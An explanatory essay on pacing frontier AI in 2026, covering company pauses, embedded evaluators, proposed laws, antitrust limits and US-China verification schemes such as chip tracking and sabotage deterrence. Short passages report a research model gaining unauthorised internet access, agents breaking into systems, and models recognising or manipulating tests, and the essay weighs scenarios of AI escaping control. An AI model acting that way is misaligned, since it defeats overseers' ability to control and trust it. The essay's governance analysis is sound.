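AI differs from most of these technologies because it is useful for almost everything. Sweden could give up nuclear weapons and keep its reactors, but a country that gave up AI would lose some military strength as well as the gains to its factories, laboratories and offices. General-purpose technologies such as electricity strengthen armies partly by making the whole economy more productive. The commercial incentive to develop AI is also much stronger. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which removes much of its doubt about whether anyone is really tempted to pursue the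 technology.

AI models can be copied, which makes a decision to build one harder to undo. Inspectors in South Africa could account for uranium, but no inspector could be sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model. New frontier models are easier to control because training them takes large data centers, which are harder to hide than a germ-weapons line in a drug factory. But AI Impacts notes that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

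The taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was small and new, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built their careers on it. Partial restraint may also help less with AI than with nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping half the plants does half as much good as stopping them all. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power still wouldn't be enough.

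On the most hopeful reading of these cases, societies rarely had to refuse a whole technology. Japanese villagers kept their hunting guns, biologists went on making vaccines, and fertility clinics still treat patients without using cloning. A ban on superintelligence could likewise leave most of today's AI in use. Dafoe's mechanism also favors a technology only if it gives its users an advantage. If superintelligence would escape its builders' control, a state that builds it gains no advantage over one that doesn't, and Grace's comparison with eating sand applies.

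The danger of superintelligence may not be obvious until very late. Each step toward it could bring profits and military strength, so a developer that stopped one step early would fall behind rivals who took that step and survived. None of the refusals above held against a rival that was visibly growing richer and stronger each year from the refused technology. Japan came closest, but its isolation ended when the steamships arrived.

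An accident could change how people see the danger. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and AI Impacts thinks such "warning shots" help shape opinion for decades. But people don't reliably draw the right lesson from them. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

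## Can a leading company or state hold back credibly?

A promise to slow down is hardest to believe when the company or state making it would gain from breaking it. Rivals may still believe it if breaking it would seriously harm whoever made it, if they can check whether the work has slowed, and if an outside body such as a regulator or court can enforce it. A company that announces a pause on its website, with no inspectors on site and no law to enforce the pause, risks only its reputation if it resumes work.

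### Promises that nobody could enforce

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month halt covering all AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies didn't act. No major developer stopped, and no government stepped in. Signing required no sacrifice, and Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI a few months after he signed.

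Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can see what goes wrong in current models. But governments and companies could also have used a pause in 2023 to develop ways to check on each other, which they still lacked three years later.

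Anthropic made a more exact promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy described levels of dangerous capability, with safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. But Anthropic itself ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the new policy, according to *What's Happening Now*, it promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals. Matching rivals makes sense for a company afraid of losing its lead, but if every company promises only that, none has to be the first to increase its safety efforts.

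Dropping the promise doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Nine months later it went public in what The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) calls a record-breaking debut.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together, as Quartz (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists three things this would require, none of which existed: a way for companies to confirm that their rivals had stopped, an agreed threshold for "too fast", and a body with the standing to call a pause.

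According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people at leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement asked for the means to slow down later, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and did not require signers to stop anything.

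### What stopped in 2026

Some work did stop that year, though never for long.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Several weeks | Anyone who tried to use them |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two weeks | OpenAI's staff |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's staff |
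| November to January | Pretraining, the first main stage of training, of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's staff and embedded evaluators |
| From November 30 | Use of each new frontier model at Anthropic to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic's staff and embedded evaluators |

The US government forced the June halt. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply, Fortune reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. The episode showed that a government can take a product off the market quickly, but the order covered access to the models, not the training of new ones.

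Both of OpenAI's pauses affected training. Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The second, which OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also argue from evidence that a model is safe, and the model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

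These changes would make a longer pause easier to carry out, but OpenAI paused to fix its own systems, asked nothing of its rivals and decided for itself when to resume. Nobody could have confirmed either pause by looking at the products on sale. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference on September 29, in the middle of the second pause.

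Anthropic delayed pretraining without an incident to prompt it. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. He also said the delay would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Customers notice a pause in releases, but it may not slow development at all, because a company can keep using its unreleased models to build the next ones. Rivals who judge only by releases could therefore believe a company is holding back when it is still developing models in secret.

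### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps to address this problem. In the first, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals.

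By October, six employees of METR were working inside Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

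The arrangement soon produced a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A second opinion matters because whoever decides that a model has crossed a threshold also decides when any promise tied to that threshold takes effect.

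*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

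A company can limit what its evaluators publish and ignore what they find. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report publicly that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it can't make Anthropic stop.

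### From voluntary steps to law

The federal government had so far relied on companies to regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legal obligations.

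Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

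An earlier framework from Anthropic, summarized by The Decoder, proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, because companies might otherwise choose the most lenient one. It also includes protections for whistleblowers and civil penalties for false statements.

The most novel proposal in the November essay is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future frontier models. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one, and the effect would grow as the loop sped up. For example, a 14-day wait would lengthen a 120-day development cycle by at most 12%, but a 20-day cycle by up to 70%. The real delay would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

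Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waits and pauses would delay AI progress. Applying a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout. The six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low.

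Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous models would require officials to judge what risk is unacceptable, and Lifland sees no way to avoid disputes over those judgments. With a cap, inspectors could at least measure how much computing power companies use.

The 14-day offer leaves Häggström almost speechless. Before the November essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changes that proposed speed from 50 to 85. He imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Even if all work on the next model stopped during each wait, waiting 14 days after each generation would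 add 84 days in total, while the proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible because testing, security and resident evaluators cost money that a trillion-dollar company can afford more easily than a newcomer. A rule that slowed everyone equally could also preserve the current leader's position, and in late 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front.

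Parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Amodei wants the rules to cover Anthropic's internal research, where a leading company has the most to hide. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him opposing legal immunity for companies that show they complied with the new rules. A company that mainly wanted protection from the law would probably have asked for that immunity.

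Other critics focus on Anthropic's own conduct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that any company can restrain an industry it profits from. Karpf notes that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay selling shares. The timing had already raised suspicion in June, when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause days after filing for the sale. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that skeptics saw the call as a business strategy, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out the same timing to Chinese readers.

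On November 18, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the dropped commitments to pause. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed.

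Sacks thinks Anthropic is seeking too much regulation, while many safety researchers think it restrains itself too little. Their doubts about motive matter most for voluntary promises, which depend on the company's good faith. A law that gives regulators real access and real penalties can restrain a company whose motives are bad. Motive still matters when the company helps write the law, since it may know better than legislators which requirements it could evade.

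### Investors, staff and voters

Investors had reason to dislike a slowdown. AI stocks fell in the week after the September calls for restraint, and Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and data centers could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, so a serious slowdown would do damage well beyond the AI companies. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how the company could reach a value above $2 trillion, but also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed its share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

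Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't panic, perhaps only because they thought the restraint was too small to matter.

If a company breaks a promise, its employees can hurt it by leaving or speaking out. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few have done this, rivals almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then join the race for superintelligence as well as the one for safety.

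In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. The following month, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for resignation in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Resignations pressure a company, but they also remove some of the people most likely to notice and report a broken promise.

Elections make it hard to predict who will write the rules. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

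Lawmakers also disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A bipartisan House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Preemption affects credibility because a state that can enforce its own law is another outsider that can make a company keep its commitments. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave companies less constrained than before.

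### Antitrust law

American antitrust law lets a company decide on its own to slow down but forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A court might therefore find it illegal for AI developers to agree that each will slow down only if the others do.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

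Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use an exemption to hide coordination on prices or products. Guidance carries less of that risk, but private customers could still sue. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

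### One company, an industry or one state

A single company can credibly hold back for a few weeks. It can stop a training run, and evaluators can confirm this without revealing how the model works. They would need far less secret information than METR's assessment of Anthropic's research required. A promise to stay slow for years is much less credible. Investors can press the company to resume, its leaders can rewrite the policy, and nobody outside can enforce the original. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he names no test that would show outsiders when that point had come.

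Companies bound by the same law could make a stronger promise. Each would know that its domestic rivals faced the same penalties, and regulators could inspect models the public never sees. The United States had no such law in early December 2026, although California and New York already required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and test results. Even a good federal law would cover only companies within its jurisdiction. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cause delays shorter than the six-to-nine-month lead over China that Sacks claims. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any such lead.

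A state acting alone can control its companies, as the June order showed, but no higher authority can control the state. A new Congress or president can repeal the law, and rivals may suspect that it doesn't apply to secret government work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in June Anthropic reportedly had engineers working on offensive cyber operations inside the National Security Agency. China would have little reason to trust a halt that exempted such work.

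Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. China could believe the pause at first, because the United States would be visibly giving up part of its lead. As the lead shrank, both governments would increasingly expect the United States to start again, unless they had agreed on limits that each could check.

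## International limits on frontier AI and how to check them

A limit that two rival governments can check has to be more exact than a promise to slow down. They must choose what to limit, such as the computing power that goes into a model, what the model can do, or the amount of AI research that companies let AI carry out. They must also settle which countries have to join, how inspectors would catch cheating, what would happen to a country that cheated, and who could raise or lift the limit. Sam Altman said in September that a deal between America and China would be "like a one-page document", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Researchers' attempts to work out such a deal are much longer.

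Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known by its subtitle, Plan A, would let AI advance under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage.

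| | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | What AI models can do | Any attempt to dominate through AI |
| Who must agree | The US and China, then nearly every state | The US and China | Nobody |
| How rivals check | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews | Chip tracking, audits of each other's data centers | Spying |
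| What happens to a cheat | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Loss of computers within the other side's reach | Cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers |
| How the limit ends | When experts can show that superintelligence would be safe | In agreed steps, until about 2040 | No agreed end |

### A ban on large training runs

The MIRI treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require permission and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could carry out smaller runs, and people could keep using existing AI models. The limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

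Nobody could gather more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI often uses. Sixteen would pass 10²² operations in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would soon weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single invention can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

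For this reason the treaty also restricts research, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the chip limits meaningful. They would allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later draft adds much more detail about who would run the system. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powerful states could join, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. Other countries would face a mix of rewards and sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere,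 might gain a couple of years.

The best argument for such a severe treaty is that it would stop AI development before anyone has a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. The restrictions would end only when researchers had been solving safety problems for several years and broadly agreed on how to make superintelligence safe.

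The treaty's main weakness is that the time when it could work as planned may already be passing. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work if governments adopted it in late 2025. They wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, but models already do much of that work. A government that adopted the treaty now might have to restrict how companies use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections.

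Monitoring chips and researchers could also help a repressive government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think the alternative is worse. They write that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

### A ceiling that both countries raise

Countries would give up much less under Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its creators think people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it. In their scenario, the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040, and the economy still roughly doubles every year.

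*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which few companies design and few factories make. They would then find existing chips and move them to licensed data centers that each side could audit. In the early 2030s they would raise the limit on AI abilities at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those AIs, confined to guarded data centers, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

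The AI Futures Project assumes that America makes only good decisions, but it tries to predict realistically how other countries would behave, which includes cheating when that would benefit them. In this scenario, China agrees to limits because it shares some of the fears about AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The plan has a deadline partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The other reason is that some chips could stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. For a country with a million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be 15,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, those chips would pass the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations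 in about 19 hours.

Plan A can tolerate this because it estimates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That estimate matters a great deal, and members of the team disagreed about it while writing. The estimate would be too long if a secret project, or a small laboratory outside the agreement, found a way to train AI with far fewer chips. Plan A tries to slow such discoveries, but critics doubt it would slow them enough.

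Even a shared ceiling on AI wouldn't keep the United States and China equal if one used AI better. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. If they started level, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor, so inspectors would have to check factories as well as data centers.

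Plan A's greatest strength is that each side keeps getting something it wants, so neither has to choose between safety and all the benefits of AI. It is weakest in its political assumptions. The United States would have to keep to the plan through at least three presidential elections. Around 2040, both governments would also give AIs the final say over their nuclear weapons, which many supporters of the earlier parts would probably refuse.

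### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already in roughly this position. They recommend that governments make clear in advance what they would do, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

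The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In the example of Northland and Southland, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If sabotage would leave the racer with 1, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage is above one in three. The rival gets 0 if it does nothing, so it has a reason to carry out its threat unless it expects the retaliation to be even worse.

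Deterrence needs no treaty, inspectors or new technology, so it could restrain even states that would never let foreigners into their data centers. Katzke and Futerman warn that a nuclear-armed state might attack a superintelligence project. Under deterrence, the risk of such an attack is a reason not to start the project.

A state that relies on sabotage needs much of the same information as a treaty inspector and has to get it by spying. Satellites can spot a large new data center, but not a better algorithm found by researchers inside an old one. Attacking too early may start a war over a harmless project, while a state that waits too long may find that the project has finished or that copies of the model exist elsewhere. The threat of sabotage also does little to slow two countries that advance side by side, and it doesn't protect either of them from losing control of its own AI.

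Deterrence and a treaty are more alike than they seem, because Scher and colleagues would also let treaty members disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions failed. A treaty would give governments better evidence before they reached that point and would define violations in advance.

### From chip counts to whistleblowers

Inspectors would first work out how many AI chips each country has. For new chips, they could station auditors at the factories and follow each shipment to its buyer. Finding chips already in use is harder. Inspectors could compare the makers' sales records with what owners declare, then look for unexplained electricity use or shipments that never reached their stated destination. Governments already have most of these tools. Large clusters are difficult to hide because they use so much power, but small groups of chips are much easier to conceal.

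Inspectors can then visit the data centers to count the machines, check serial numbers and return at short notice to see whether anything has moved. Nuclear inspectors do similar work, so the main obstacle is getting permission. That may be hard because a visitor could steal a company's secrets or learn where to target a missile strike.

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), so counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Training across many chips usually requires them to exchange large amounts of data, so engineers could make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that parts of this technique are in development but much remains to be done.

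Inspectors need a record of the work done at a data center that may carry out some training. Devices attached to the chips could store a fingerprint of the data passing between chips. The operator would declare what each job was, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to see whether the fingerprints match. If 300 jobs are disguised training and inspectors rerun 1% of all jobs, the chance that they miss all 300 is about 5%.

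This technology isn't ready. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, and both governments would have to trust the equipment that compares the results and keep it from leaking secrets. Alexander expects that suitable monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years. Security features built into the chips could do some of the monitoring, but Scher and colleagues consider remote checks too immature to replace on-site inspections. Their proposed treaty would at first give inspectors continuous physical access.

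The last set of checks relies on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, notice when well-known researchers stop publishing, and protect those who report a secret project. Whistleblower programs and intelligence agencies already exist. A defector exposed the Soviet germ-weapons program, which shows the value of these sources, but the state had kept the program secret for a long time. Better lie detectors might help, though they could also strengthen police states.

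Using several methods makes cheating harder. If three checks based on chips and three based on people each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, and they fail independently, a project escapes all six less than 5% of the time. But the chip checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, so a project in a completely hidden data center avoids all three and has about a 22% chance of escaping the others.

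Somebody must also interpret the evidence. A gap in the chip count might be a bookkeeping error or the first sign of a secret project, and the two governments could disagree about which it is. Gan's calculation suggests that even a one-in-three chance of exposure may deter cheating, but only if exposure leads to a timely response.

### What to measure

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count it, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. A limit on capability, as in Plan A, more closely targets what people fear, but it depends on tests that companies can prepare for and that models may recognize. METR has also found the abilities most relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure. A limit on automated research would address the feedback loop directly, though inspectors would need to see how companies work from day to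 day.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

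To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a passage and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. The formula is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. A lower number means a better model. Perplexity is useful because it is a single figure that changes smoothly as models improve, and it avoids arguments over how to grade answers. Companies would still need to use the same text, keep it out of their models' training data, and allow for the different ways models divide up words.

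Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A developer could, for instance, make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at writing software.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep increasing its model's abilities. The objection seems right for a limit based on perplexity alone, but inspectors could still use perplexity as a warning sign alongside computing power and tests of dangerous abilities.

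*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on signs that AI is approaching a dangerous ability faster than safeguards can keep up. These might include AI doing much more research on its own, more skillful attempts to manipulate tests, or an unexplained jump in chip use. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would require developers to slow or pause specified kinds of work once the signs appeared, rather than set a general speed limit.

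On this view, Washington and Beijing need to agree only that neither wants to lose control of AI, and then make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the deal is in each side's interest. They don't need to trust each other or agree about censorship, surveillance or military power. This is a trust dilemma with inspections, and the approach fails if either government regards losing the race as worse than the catastrophe of losing control. The governments would also have to set the warning levels before they knew which country would reach them first, because the leader would later have a reason to dispute them.

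### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Public pressure for a limit is considerable, at least in America. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition. In the institute's polling, only about 5% of Americans wanted AI development to continue quickly and without regulation. The statement doesn't specify a threshold, an inspector or a penalty, so people could sign it without deciding which of these designs they would accept. The polling also doesn't measure opinion in China.

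Official talks have moved slowly. In 2024 the two governments declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, then held no formal AI talks until 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise.

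Thorbecke recommends keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest so that neither side can use it as a bargaining chip. But China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials had hoped instead for a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate.

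Xi then visited Washington. At the White House on September 24, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the governments agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

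Such a channel could help if a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into systems at home, because a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it wasn't under attack. But in mid-November, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them.

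The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

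The official Chinese account is more cautious. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report doesn't mention agreed guardrails or a military pledge. The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, a deal on superintelligence could therefore concern any AI.

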